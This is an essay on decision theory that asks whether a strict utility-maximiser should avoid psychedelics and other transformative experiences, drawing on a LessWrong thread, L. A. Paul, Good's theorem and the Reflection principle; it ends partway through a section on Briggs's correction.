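# Should a Utility-Maximiser Avoid Mind-Altering Experiences?

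## What the question asks, and what a utility-maximiser is

A mind-altering experience is one that may lastingly change a person's beliefs, moods, abilities or values by means other than ordinary evidence and argument. Psychedelic drugs are the usual example, but long meditation retreats, religious conversion, becoming a parent and electrical stimulation of the brain also count. These experiences pose a problem for decision theory, the study of rational choice, because the standard theory judges an option by how well it serves the chooser's values, and some of these experiences may replace those values. Someone who follows the theory strictly may therefore seem to have a general reason to refuse such experiences.

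A user named pwno briefly made the case for refusing in *Is it rational to take psilocybin?*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. LessWrong Wiki's *2009 Articles* lists pwno as the author and places the post between two others, which *information cascades*, an index page on the mirror site GreaterWrong, dates to 6 and 9 March 2009. The post quotes a news report on volunteers who had taken psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", 14 months earlier. Of these, 64 per cent still felt at least a moderate increase in well-being or life satisfaction, and 61 per cent reported at least a moderate change in their behaviour that they considered positive. Setting bad trips aside, pwno asked whether readers would take the drug if they were guaranteed such results.

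pwno's own answer was no. A rational person picks the plan that best serves their goals, given what they know. pwno thought a psychedelic could hardly make him better at serving his current goals than he was sober. Any benefit would then have to come from changing his preferences so that he cared about different things. He wanted to keep the preferences he had, so he would rather not take the drug.

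The argument's weak point is the step from "it will not make me a better planner" to "it must change what I want". That step assumes a drug can benefit a person in only those two ways, and most of the replies dispute that assumption.

Several commenters compared the drug to foreign travel. One argued that a trip to Peru does not change a traveller's preferences but supplies facts that the traveller lacked. Psychedelics might likewise supply facts about one's own mind, such as how it filters perception, that are otherwise hard to learn. Another commenter said that a person can read everything about India and still not know what it is like to be in Mumbai. In response, pwno asked how anyone could be certain that the drug's only lasting effect was to provide information. He imagined becoming more emotional towards others and quitting everything to join a charity. He granted that this might happen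 because he had learned something, in which case charity was what he had really wanted all along, but he was not convinced. The commenter who had brought up Peru admitted to not knowing either, and added that side effects on a person's goals are sometimes too slight for that person to detect. This is weak reassurance, since the drug may have changed the person who is trying to detect them.

Other commenters doubted that the reported benefits involved preferences. One described going from grouchy to cheerful after a good meal without any change in beliefs or preference ordering, and saw no reason to treat a higher baseline of happiness differently. This commenter asked whether those who refuse psilocybin would also refuse Prozac if they were depressed and it worked. The reply fits the first survey figure well, because the volunteers spoke of feeling more creative, self-confident, flexible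 and optimistic. It fits the second less well, because people can change their behaviour when they feel better, know more or want something else, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

In a further reply, a commenter accepted that preferences might change but denied that this was always bad. People have preferences about their preferences. The commenter, for example, wanted to like healthier food because that would conflict less with wanting to stay fit. In response, pwno conceded the point, but only for new preferences consistent with the old ones.

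The most cautious commenter said that human minds are fragile and that nobody should alter a system they do not understand. The commenter also pointed out that the survey's glowing reports are what one would expect from a mild form of wireheading, which means producing the signal of satisfaction directly instead of bringing about what the agent values.

Near the end of the thread, a commenter advised anyone interested in how the mind works to have at least a cursory exposure to psychedelics, but said that a person who "organizes their life around maximizing a utility function" probably should not. The commenter gave no reason for this exception, and the replies discussed only the general advice. Whether the exception is right depends on what a utility function is.

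### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent prefers and how strongly. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about deciding when one's values may shift, sets out the standard theory in terms of acts, the possible states of the world, and two functions. The credence function P gives the agent's confidence, between 0 and 1, that a given state is the actual one if the agent performs a given act. The utility function U gives the value that the agent places on performing the act in that state. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

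EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s), summed over all states s.

A strict utility-maximiser is an agent that always takes the act with the highest expected utility, according to the utility function it has when it chooses.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to go on a week-long retreat. Staying at home has a utility of 0, a good retreat 10, and a bad one −20. If the person thinks a good retreat has a probability of 0.8 and a bad one 0.2, the expected utility of going is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. This is more than 0, so a strict maximiser goes. If the probability of a bad retreat is one third, the two options have equal expected utility, and if it is higher, the maximiser stays at home.

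The particular numbers mean less than they appear to. If we double each utility and add 1, the outcomes become 21, −39 and 1, and the expected utility of going is 9 against 1 for staying, so the choice is the same. Pettigrew compares this with temperature: 20°C looks twice as hot as 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. It makes sense to compare differences in utility, but not to call one outcome four times as good as another. On either set of numbers, a bad retreat is twice as far below staying at home as a good one is above it.

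In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's preferences must fit this pattern. Their axioms concern preferences among lotteries, which are options with known chances of various outcomes. The agent must either prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Its preferences must not run in a circle. If it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to it as B. And if it prefers A to B, it must also prefer a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place. An agent who meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and its preferences determine that function except for the kind of rescaling just described. Pettigrew's version replaces the known chances with the agent's own credences.

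The phrase "as if" affects who falls under the exception made in the thread. Pettigrew distinguishes two interpretations of the theory. On the constructivist interpretation, preferences are fundamental, and a theorist derives the utility function from them as a summary. Anyone with sufficiently orderly preferences then counts as a maximiser, even if they have never calculated anything, so advice to maximisers to abstain would apply to all of them. On the realist interpretation, which Pettigrew adopts, utilities record what the agent values, and preferences follow from them. The commenter presumably had in mind someone who consciously deliberates in this second way, perhaps with a rather short list of goals, though the theory does not require the list to be short.

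### What a utility function may count

The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but not what they are about. A utility function may assign value to how the agent's life feels, to facts about the world that the agent never learns, or to novelty for its own sake.

A thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) illustrates the difference between the first two. Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked by stimulating their brain while their body floated in a tank. While inside, the person would falsely believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to decline a lifetime in the machine because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they had.

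Suppose two people each assign a utility of 10 to success with a novel and 0 to failure, and each has a three-in-ten chance of success if they try to write one. For the first, success means feeling triumphant. The machine supplies that feeling with certainty, so plugging in has an expected utility of 10, while trying to write has 3. For the second, success means that the novel exists, so plugging in has an expected utility of 0 and trying still has 3. Both satisfy the axioms and maximise expected utility, but the first plugs in and the second tries to write. A third person, who values new kinds of experience for their own sake, might want an afternoon in the machine but see little point in a second year.

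Nozick's case also affects how to read the survey, because everyone inside the machine would report high life satisfaction, even a person who had good reason not to enter. A satisfaction score is therefore good evidence about the part of a utility function that concerns how life feels, but much poorer evidence about the rest.

The bluntest reply to pwno came from another commenter, johnny_abacus, who argued that the point of being rational is to maximise "expected life value", so if psilocybin raises it, refusing is irrational by construction. The inference is sound, but it doesn't settle whether psilocybin does raise expected life value, which depends on what the person cares about. A 64 per cent rate of improvement is a strong reason to take the drug for someone who cares a good deal about feeling confident and optimistic, but a weak one for someone who cares mainly about a piece of work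 that the drug would neither help nor hinder.

### Four things an experience can change

In a later comment, johnny_abacus separated the ability to decide well from the weights a person puts on possible futures. The distinction is useful but too coarse, because it leaves out several effects that people in the thread debated. An experience can change four things, which enter the calculation at different places.

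The experience can change the agent's information. The traveller comes back from Peru with new evidence and updates their credences as that evidence warrants, but their utility function doesn't change.

A mind-altering experience can change how an agent feels and what it can do. One commenter reported that mushrooms had left them able to clear their head of thoughts and keep it clear. Another reported becoming more willing to take on challenges that might end in failure. Such effects change which actions the agent can take and how likely each is to succeed. They may also be outcomes that the agent's existing utility function already ranks.

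A mind-altering experience can change how reliably the agent's credences follow the evidence afterwards. The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Yes, Make Psychedelics Legally Available, but Don't Forget the Risks*, repeats the writer Michael Pollan's warning that psychedelics increase suggestibility, and adds that this leaves users open to bizarre claims such as apocalyptic predictions. An agent whose beliefs have become less reliable may still maximise expected utility faultlessly, but using the wrong probabilities. If the person considering the retreat came to see a one-in-two risk of a bad week as one in five, they would calculate an expected utility of 4 and go, when the true figure is −5.

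An experience can also change a person's values, that is, the utility function itself. Pettigrew describes friends who had ranked time with a child below time with friends, and who reversed that ranking after a new child arrived. They liked their friends no less than before, and they need not have discovered any fact they had earlier overlooked.

pwno's argument applies only to this last kind of change. It rests on what later writers call goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its present utility function because doing so serves its present goals.

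One commenter answered pwno by imagining two drugs. Drug A removes irrational fears and worries, and drug B makes the user happy by stimulating the brain's pleasure centres. Someone who is terrified of spiders and lives among harmless ones loses many hours to nervousness and would gain by taking A. So would someone whose fear of speaking up, or of not finishing a thesis, keeps them from what they already want. In these cases A changes mood and ability, and taking it is the better choice by the user's present utility function. The commenter would refuse B as contrary to their current preferences. Another participant said of wireheading in general that a person too busy with bliss loses the chance of everything else they value. This loss of ability counts against B even if the drug leaves the user's values unchanged. But an agent whose utility function counts only pleasure loses nothing it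 values, and should take B.

Drug A is less harmless than it looks. Its inventor also imagined an army commander who cannot sleep because his troops are killing civilians. Drug A might remove his distress by much the same mechanism that cures a fear of spiders, and he would sleep soundly and carry on. If the distress is a false alarm, removing it changes only his mood. If it is part of how he values other people's lives, removing it changes his values. If it is a sign that he is doing wrong, removing it makes him a worse judge of his own conduct. In pwno's variant, drug A makes a contented thesis-writer with a job at Starbucks give up both for charity. He would refuse it even if the new life brought more bliss. The inventor of the two drugs admitted that they are hard to tell apart in practice, because either could produce the survey results and a form of B might only make users believe that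 their behaviour had improved.

Experiences that involve no drug are mixed in the same way. A religious convert may describe the conversion as learning a truth, while a sceptical friend calls it a lapse of judgement, and both may agree that the convert now wants different things. Meditation trains the ability to pay attention, and in some traditions it is also meant to loosen a person's attachments. A surgeon who stimulates a patient's brain to stop a tremor is trying to improve an ability, but may also change the patient's mood. With parenthood, the change of values is often the effect that people foresee most clearly, but the choice still depends on what is in their present utility function. Someone who now values evenings with friends for their own sake must count missing them as a loss, even if they won't mind once they are a parent. If they value those evenings only for the contentment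 they bring, they can count their later contentment as a parent instead, and so have less reason to avoid parenthood.

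## Putting a utility on an experience one has never had

A prospective parent who counts future contentment as a reason to have a child needs to estimate how contented they will be. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can do this before the child arrives, at least not in the way people want to. Her argument depends on what she calls an epistemically transformative experience, one that a person must have to know what it feels like.

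Paul's small example is the durian, a pungent tropical fruit. Someone can read about it and question everyone who has eaten it, and still not know how it tastes. Her large example is becoming a vampire. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula arriving at midnight with an offer that he will never repeat. Friends who have already accepted are delighted, and say that one has to become a vampire to understand why. But vampires have a reputation for manipulating people, and the bite may have distorted what these friends want. Vampirism is therefore also personally transformative, Paul's term for an experience that changes a person's core preferences. The durian better isolates the problem of not knowing what an experience is like before having it, because people don't expect eating a fruit to change their core preferences.

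The idea that some things can be learned only by experience owes much to the philosopher Frank Jackson. In 1986 he described Mary, a colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like, which her books could not teach her. Jackson meant the case to show that some facts are not physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that it also supports Paul's claim that description is no substitute for experience. Paul adds that Mary cannot tell beforehand whether red will fill her with joy or dread.

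The challenge to decision theory then runs as follows:

1. To choose by expected utility, a person must assign a utility to each possible outcome.
2. In some choices, the utility of an outcome depends largely on what it is like to live through it.
3. If the experience is of a new kind, the person cannot know what it is like until they have had it.
4. So they cannot assign the utility beforehand, and cannot work out the expected utility of any option that might lead to the experience.

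This is a problem only on the realist interpretation, since on the constructivist one preferences come first and there is no prior utility to discover. Even for a realist, the argument is no reason to abstain, because someone who cannot calculate the expected utility of taking psilocybin cannot show that it is lower than that of staying sober.

The argument also applies to far more than parenthood and drugs. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, imagine that Mary has left her room and someone asks her on a date. If there is any chance that the date will eventually lead to children, she needs a utility for parenthood before she can accept. Almost every choice has some remote outcome of this kind. Paul later confined her challenge to high-stakes choices, but steps 1 to 4 have no such restriction, so there is reason to suspect that one of them is false.

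### Treating the missing utility as an ordinary uncertainty

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, accepts that the person does not know the utility and proposes to treat this like any other uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain considers both possibilities and gives each a probability. Someone who doesn't know how much they would value an experience can do the same with several possible utility functions, u₁, u₂ and so on. Each state of the world s then splits into finer states, in which s holds and the person's utility function is a particular uᵢ. The expected utility becomes

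EU(a) = Σ P(s and my utility function is uᵢ | a) × uᵢ(a, s), summed over all s and all i.

The person can write this down without knowing what any of the experiences is like. The possible utilities are just numbers. Which one is right is an empirical question, and other people's reports are evidence about it.

*Learning from boundlessness* (2026) reports a survey of psychedelic users in which 90 people evaluated their "psychedelic transformation". Of these, 58 called it positive, 22 mixed and 4 negative, and 6 gave none of these answers. Suppose that a person considering the drug assigns a utility of 0 to not taking it, 10 to taking it and turning out like the first group, −2 to turning out like the second and −50 to turning out like the third. Leaving out the 6, the probabilities are 58/84, 22/84 and 4/84, or roughly 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The expected utility of taking the drug is then 6.9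 − 0.5 − 2.4 = 4, so a strict maximiser takes it.

The calculation can start after all, though the result is fragile. If the missing 6 people all had negative experiences, the expected utility falls to 0.4. If 7 more people with a negative verdict had answered the survey, it would be slightly below zero. Turning words into numbers also takes some guesswork, since "positive" might describe either a pleasant weekend or the end of a long depression. Better surveys could reduce these faults in the evidence without anyone having to know in advance what the drug is like.

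Dougherty and colleagues reject step 4 more directly. They distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. In their example, Mary hears of a free fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. It gives visitors an experience that almost none of them has had before, and all of its thousands of visitors have said they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has very good reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough about torture to refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars.

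Besides relying on testimony, we can judge an unfamiliar experience by observing others or by comparing it with experiences we have had. We can see that a dog racing along a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Someone who dislikes anchovies and soy sauce can expect to dislike Vegemite, an Australian spread that is also intensely salty and savoury. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, an overview of the debate, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. If that is right, novelty alone is no reason to distrust one's forecast of an experience, although forecasts of familiar events may not be very good either.

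Dougherty and colleagues also suggest why Paul's conclusion seemed plausible. Mary's trouble is mostly that she doesn't know which of several experiences she will have, such as a frightening or a delightful one. Someone under a grey sky is likewise unsure whether they will walk home wet or dry, although they know what both are like. Decision theory is designed to deal with this kind of ignorance. The point has some force for psychedelics, because even a practised user cannot be sure how the next session will go.

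Decision theory deals less well with evidence that is too thin or confused to support a probability. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident one should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers reply that one should sometimes have a range of credences instead of a single number. In the earlier example of the retreat, a person whose credence in a bad week ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 gets expected utilities from 4 down to −5, so they can't decide whether to go just by maximising expected utility. This is a gap in the theory's advice, but it isn't specific to new experiences.

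### Choosing without the missing value

Another reply is that the missing value often makes no difference to the choice. Villiger attributes this view to several writers, including Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson. Suppose someone offers psilocybin to a nurse who is alone on a night ward. If she puts a utility of −30 on leaving her patients unattended, she should accept only if the experience is worth more than 30 to her. She can be confident that it isn't, and refuse, without a closer estimate. The known facts can also favour the unknown option. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Rachel McKinnon's argument that gender transition can be rational even for someone who doesn't know exactly what life afterwards will be like. Many trans people suffer severe depression and a risk of suicide before they transition, and the prospect of continuing like that can make it rational to go ahead.

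Villiger defends Paul's claim that the unknown value of an experience might always be large enough, in either direction, to outweigh everything the person does know. But a maximiser weights each possible value by its probability, so the mere possibility of such a large value is not enough. A credence of one in a hundred that an experience would be worth 1,000 adds 10 to its expected utility, which could easily reverse a decision. But the person needs some reason to hold a credence that high, and to think a benefit of that size is more likely than an equally large harm. If they have neither, it is reasonable to rank the options by what they do know.

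### Authenticity and other people's reports

Paul also argues that even if reports yield a number, choosing by that number is not authentic. She wants people to make major choices from their own point of view, by imagining what each future would be like for them. In her example, Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one solely because of evidence that childlessness would maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre and thinks Sally has given up her autonomy for the sake of rationality.

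The example is less convincing than it looks. If Sally wants a child because she expects it to make her happy, evidence that it won't is relevant to her own reason. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, says that Sally would surrender her autonomy if she let a social scientist decide for her, but not if she merely used the scientist's findings. Pettigrew makes a similar point with a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents place a high value on being a parent. A reader with no other evidence might be 70 per cent confident that they would too. If the reader then learned that the respondents had drastically different values in every other respect, the reader would discard that figure, which someone merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to do.

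According to Villiger, Paul would regard a choice as inauthentic even if the chooser miraculously knew the exact value of the outcome, unless they had learned it by imagining the outcome. Authenticity is then a demand about how to decide, not about whether the value is known, and a strict maximiser will respect it only to the extent that their utility function values deciding in that way. Someone who would give up 3 units of utility to avoid deciding such a matter by statistics can subtract 3 from the 4 calculated above, which leaves 1, and still take the drug.

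Sarah Moss raises a more serious problem with using the statistics. In her example, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who intends to decline one does not know that she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous experience. An undecided woman does not know this either, because she cannot rule out belonging to the group for which the figure is wrong.

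An undecided woman can still form a credence. If a quarter of all the women decline, the rate among the others must be about 63 per cent. If she thinks it equally likely that she will accept or decline, her credence in a miraculous experience should be about 37 per cent. Expected utility requires only credences, so Moss's point does not prevent the calculation. But it shows how far wrong the obvious figure can be, and nobody can make this correction for a trait they don't know to be relevant. For example, the psychedelic survey's question about a "psychedelic transformation" makes most sense to people who think they had one, and someone deciding whether to take the drug doesn't yet know if they would be among them.

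### Choosing to find out

Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover what life as a parent or a vampire is like, instead of asking what it would be like. She calls this discovery a revelation, and thinks it can be worth having whether or not the experience is pleasant. A person who can put a value on the revelation can then compare the options again. The value of revelation differs from the value of information, which depends on what one can do with the knowledge afterwards.

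Bykvist thinks the proposal works well for durian. When the fruit is safe and nothing else is at stake, curiosity is a good reason to try it, but in other cases it sounds frivolous. Someone who says "I chose to join the war because I wanted to know how it felt to fight" ignores whether the war was just, and someone who has a child in order to learn how parenthood feels fails to consider the child. He also doubts that the new question is easier to answer. If the value of a revelation lies in how it feels to have it, one cannot know that value in advance either, and learning what parenthood is like surely feels different from learning how Vegemite tastes. If one can estimate the value of a new revelation from earlier ones, one could also estimate the value of parenthood from earlier experiences of love, responsibility and lack of sleep.

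Villiger reports two further objections. If the unknown value of an experience can swamp all the other values, it can swamp the value of the revelation too. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two experiences that are new to them.

Bykvist's simpler alternative is that people sometimes want to know what something is like, just as they want other things, and this desire needs no special theory. In the retreat example, a person who puts the probability of a bad week at 0.35 gets an expected utility of −0.5 and stays at home. If they also place a value of 2 on finding out what such a week is like, the total is 1.5 and they go. If the probability of a bad week is one half, the total is −3 even with that added value, and they stay at home. On this view, a maximiser may well have a reason to try something because it is new, but must weigh that reason against everything else.

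### What the testimony is worth

Most of these replies rely on people who have already had the experience. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all of those who have experienced both, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. By this test, a psychedelic user is competent to compare psychedelic and sober evenings, while a lifelong abstainer is not. Mill knew that some people who had enjoyed the higher pleasures later gave them up for lower ones, and answered that they had lost the capacity for the higher. Both parties can use that answer here, since the user can say that the abstainer has no idea what they are missing, and the abstainer can say that the drug has spoiled the user's taste for ordinary life, the same suspicion that Paul's vampires raise.

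In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel criticised the theory that what is good for a person is whatever they would want if they were fully acquainted with every life open to them. He argued that no single judge could take in all the experiences to be compared, because some ways of living depend on not knowing the alternatives. A judge who has lived in many other ways cannot experience the life of an Amish woman who has never known any other. Similarly, someone who took LSD at twenty cannot find out what it would have been like to reach fifty without it.

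Sobel's objection is strong against someone comparing whole lives but much weaker against someone comparing two fruits, because tasting one fruit hardly alters the taste of the other. Psychedelics fall between these cases. The acute effects wear off, so a user can compare being intoxicated with being sober fairly well. A lasting change is harder to judge, because the user remembers their old life from the standpoint of the new one. Their report is still evidence of how the new life suits them. How much weight their new values should have against their old ones is a separate question.

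Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformative Trip?*, collected testimony of this kind to find out whether psychedelic experiences are transformative in Paul's sense. They interviewed 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats, most of which offered psilocybin or ayahuasca, a plant brew that contains DMT. Two researchers then searched the transcripts for signs of epistemic transformation, such as a new understanding that the person credited to the drug, and for personal changes. They found epistemic transformation in 20 of the 26 people and at least one personal change in 25. They found changes in behaviour in 19 people, desires in 18, values in 13, identity in 12 and beliefs in 10.

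The interviews are more informative than the totals. One woman felt as if she were in labour, realised how much she resented her mother, and later rang her to say that she loved and forgave her. Another participant had long known as common sense that people should forgive themselves, but said that it was very different to feel it deeply. Villiger quotes a passage in which Sobel describes experiences like this, which bring home facts whose importance a person had not felt before. A participant who had been drinking since the age of 17 said that psilocybin had made alcohol "irrelevant". In *The trip is not the transformation*, Caporuscio (2026) found that similar testimony from psilocybin trials sounded more like people describing a different version of themselves than like gradual improvement. But most of the people Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues interviewed did not feel that they had become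 a fundamentally different person, and one said that their identity had been "revealed" rather than changed.

We can't tell from these results how many users would call their experience transformative in Paul's sense. Sixteen people said yes when asked whether it had been "transformative", but the interviewers meant the word in its everyday sense and had not explained Paul's theory. The researchers identified the 20 cases of epistemic transformation by interpreting the transcripts, and their criterion differs from hers. By Paul's definition, anyone who takes a psychedelic for the first time learns what that is like, even if they come away with no insight. Conversely, an insight about one's mother might have come from psychotherapy, as Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues acknowledge. In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs says only that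 the evidence "supports" the transformative interpretation, because there are no objective criteria for either kind of transformation.

The sample also raises Moss's problem again. The researchers recruited 9 people through personal contacts and 17 through flyers that retreat organisations passed on. Twenty-one of the 26 had gone for personal development and 19 to treat a condition such as depression, addiction or grief, while only 9 mentioned curiosity. Their reports are therefore most useful to someone who is unhappy and hopes to change. A contented person who is only curious about ayahuasca can learn from them that large changes sometimes follow, but should be wary of taking 25 out of 26 as their own odds.

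## When an experience informs and when it misleads

People who consider taking a psychedelic or going on a retreat often hope to learn something that will help them decide how to live. A maximiser can estimate how much that would be worth, but the estimate depends on how likely they are to learn something true, and on what they will do if they come to believe something false.

Suppose an accountant is wondering whether to become a teacher. Staying in her career has a utility of 10. Changing has a utility of 20 if teaching suits her and 0 if it doesn't, and she thinks the probability that it suits her is 0.4. Changing therefore has an expected utility of 8, so she stays.

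Before deciding, she could have an experience that signals with 80 per cent accuracy whether teaching would suit her. She has a 0.8 chance of coming back feeling that it would if that is true, and a 0.2 chance if it is false. The probability of this favourable signal is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating credences on evidence, her credence that teaching suits her should rise to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Changing is now worth about 14.5, so she changes. After an unfavourable signal, her credence should fall to about 0.14, so she stays, which is worth 10. Averaged over the two signals, her expected utility is 12. That is 2 more than she can expect from deciding now, and this difference is the value of the information.

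### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information of this kind never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, why is it better to bet using the one based on more evidence? Good answered that a bettor who looks at more evidence can expect to choose better bets. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

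The proof takes only a few lines. Let a* be the act that the agent would choose now, and let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results of looking first. After result eₖ, the agent will take whichever act is best in the light of eₖ, and this is at least as good as a* in the same light:

max EU(a | eₖ) ≥ EU(a* | eₖ), with the maximum taken over all acts a.

Now multiply both sides by the probability of eₖ and add up over all the results. The right-hand side becomes the expected utility of a* as the agent sees it now, so

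Σ P(eₖ) × max EU(a | eₖ) ≥ EU(a*).

The left-hand side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing. It is at least as high as the expected utility of the best choice made without looking, because the accountant can always ignore what she has learned and stay where she is. So by her own reckoning, having the chance to learn can't make her worse off.

A perfectly accurate signal would raise the accountant's expected utility to 14, but the gain may be zero. If the experience were only 60 per cent accurate, a favourable signal would raise her credence to exactly 0.5, where changing is worth 10, the same as staying. She would be better informed but have no better option. An experience can therefore give her many real insights and still have no value of information, because none of them bears on a decision she has to make.

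The theorem depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for mind-altering experiences. One is that the information is free. If the accountant spends money and time worth 1 unit of utility on the retreat, its net value is 1. If she would have to spend more than 2 units' worth, she should stay at home.

Getting the information also must not change what she is deciding about. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked if he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. A pilot who takes a drug to find out whether she should keep flying may likewise change her options if her employer tests for it. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader who wants the suspense of a crime novel is choosing between the novel and a biography. She is better off not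 learning who the villain is before she chooses, even though the information is accurate and free, because it would spoil the novel.

The remaining assumptions are that the later self who will use the information updates by Bayes' rule, takes the act with the highest expected utility, and still has the same utility function. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. He also imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst act. If the later self's values have changed, it may reason and choose faultlessly but pursue something that the earlier self did not want.

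Good's theorem also assumes precise credences. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, at least on the plausible existing rules for how such agents should decide. So someone who has only a range of credences that a retreat will be bad can't rely on the theorem to guarantee that free evidence is worth having.

### When the experience may distort

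Now suppose that the experience convinces the accountant to change careers whatever the truth is. Her expected utility is then 8, the same as if she changed blindly, so she loses 2 by going. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because she has not updated by Bayes' rule.

She will usually not know in advance which kind of experience she will have. If q is the probability of distortion, her expected utility is 12(1 − q) + 8q, and the net gain over staying at home is

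12(1 − q) + 8q − 10 = 2 − 4q.

The experience pays only if q is below one half. If it also costs her 1 unit, q must be below one quarter.

The direction of the distortion matters as much as its probability. If the experience sometimes convinced people to stay in their careers whatever the truth was, the accountant would get 10 in those cases, the same as if she had never gone. The net gain would be 2(1 − q), which is never negative. A maximiser should therefore worry most about experiences that may push people into acts they currently have too little reason to perform, especially acts they can't easily undo.

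### What to believe about one's future beliefs

People often can't say what a psychedelic taught them, and it might seem that Good's theorem can't apply when there is no statement for the agent to update on. Skyrms shows that it still can. The agent may be about to have an unforeseeable experience or simply to think hard and hope for an "aha". The theorem holds as long as the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning. This means that its present credence in a claim, on the supposition that it will later have credence r in that claim, is also r:

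P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r,

where P₀ is the agent's credence now and P₁ its credence later.

This condition is the Reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 as a general requirement of rationality. It implies that an agent's present credence equals the average of the credences it may have later, weighted by how likely it is to have each. If the accountant's experience is undistorted, she meets the requirement, because her present credence that teaching would suit her is 0.4, and 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 also comes to 0.4.

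If she is certain that the experience will distort her judgement, she can't satisfy Reflection without absurdity. Suppose she knows the distortion will leave her with a credence of 0.73 whatever the truth is. By Reflection, her credence should already be 0.73, so she should resign without going.

David Christensen made the same point in 1991 with an imaginary drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who is sure she is about to take LSQ knows that she will soon have that confidence. Reflection requires her to be 99 per cent confident now that she can fly, but taking the drug is no evidence that she can.

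Van Fraassen supported his principle with a Dutch book argument, which aims to show that anyone who violates a rule would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she will take LSQ tonight. She accepts a fair bet that pays her $49.50 if she takes it and costs her $49.50 if she doesn't. If she takes it, the bookmaker then sells her a $99 ticket that pays $100 if she can fly. She can't, so she loses $49.50 overall whether or not she takes the drug.

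Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that this loss reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. Incoherent beliefs can't all be true together. A self-doubting person suspects that her beliefs are or will be incoherent, and she may have excellent evidence for it. The woman in the example would gain nothing by starting to believe that she can fly, and would do better to leave her wallet with a friend. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the guaranteed loss depends on dubious assumptions about infallibility. Without those assumptions, someone who violates Reflection but updates by Bayes' rule faces no sure loss, whereas someone who follows a different updating rule still does.

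When van Fraassen (1995) returned to Reflection, he noted that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would unbalance his mind. He defended a more general version of the principle without relying on Dutch books. Later work suggests a more modest role for Reflection, as a test of whether the agent regards a coming change as learning. According to *Superconditioning* (2024), one can represent a move from earlier to later credences as ordinary updating on evidence if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) argues from decision-making that if a learning process does not foreseeably lead to harmful decisions, then, for a finite set of possibilities, present credence must equal expected later credence. The woman awaiting LSQ violates Reflection because she rightly does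 not regard the drug's effect on her credences as learning.

### Briggs's correction

Briggs keeps Reflection for agents who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and that their evidence will be true. Hardly anyone is certain of both, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that the evidence will support. An agent who fully trusts its later self sets D at 0 and so follows Reflection. If the agent expects its later self to be too sceptical, D is negative.

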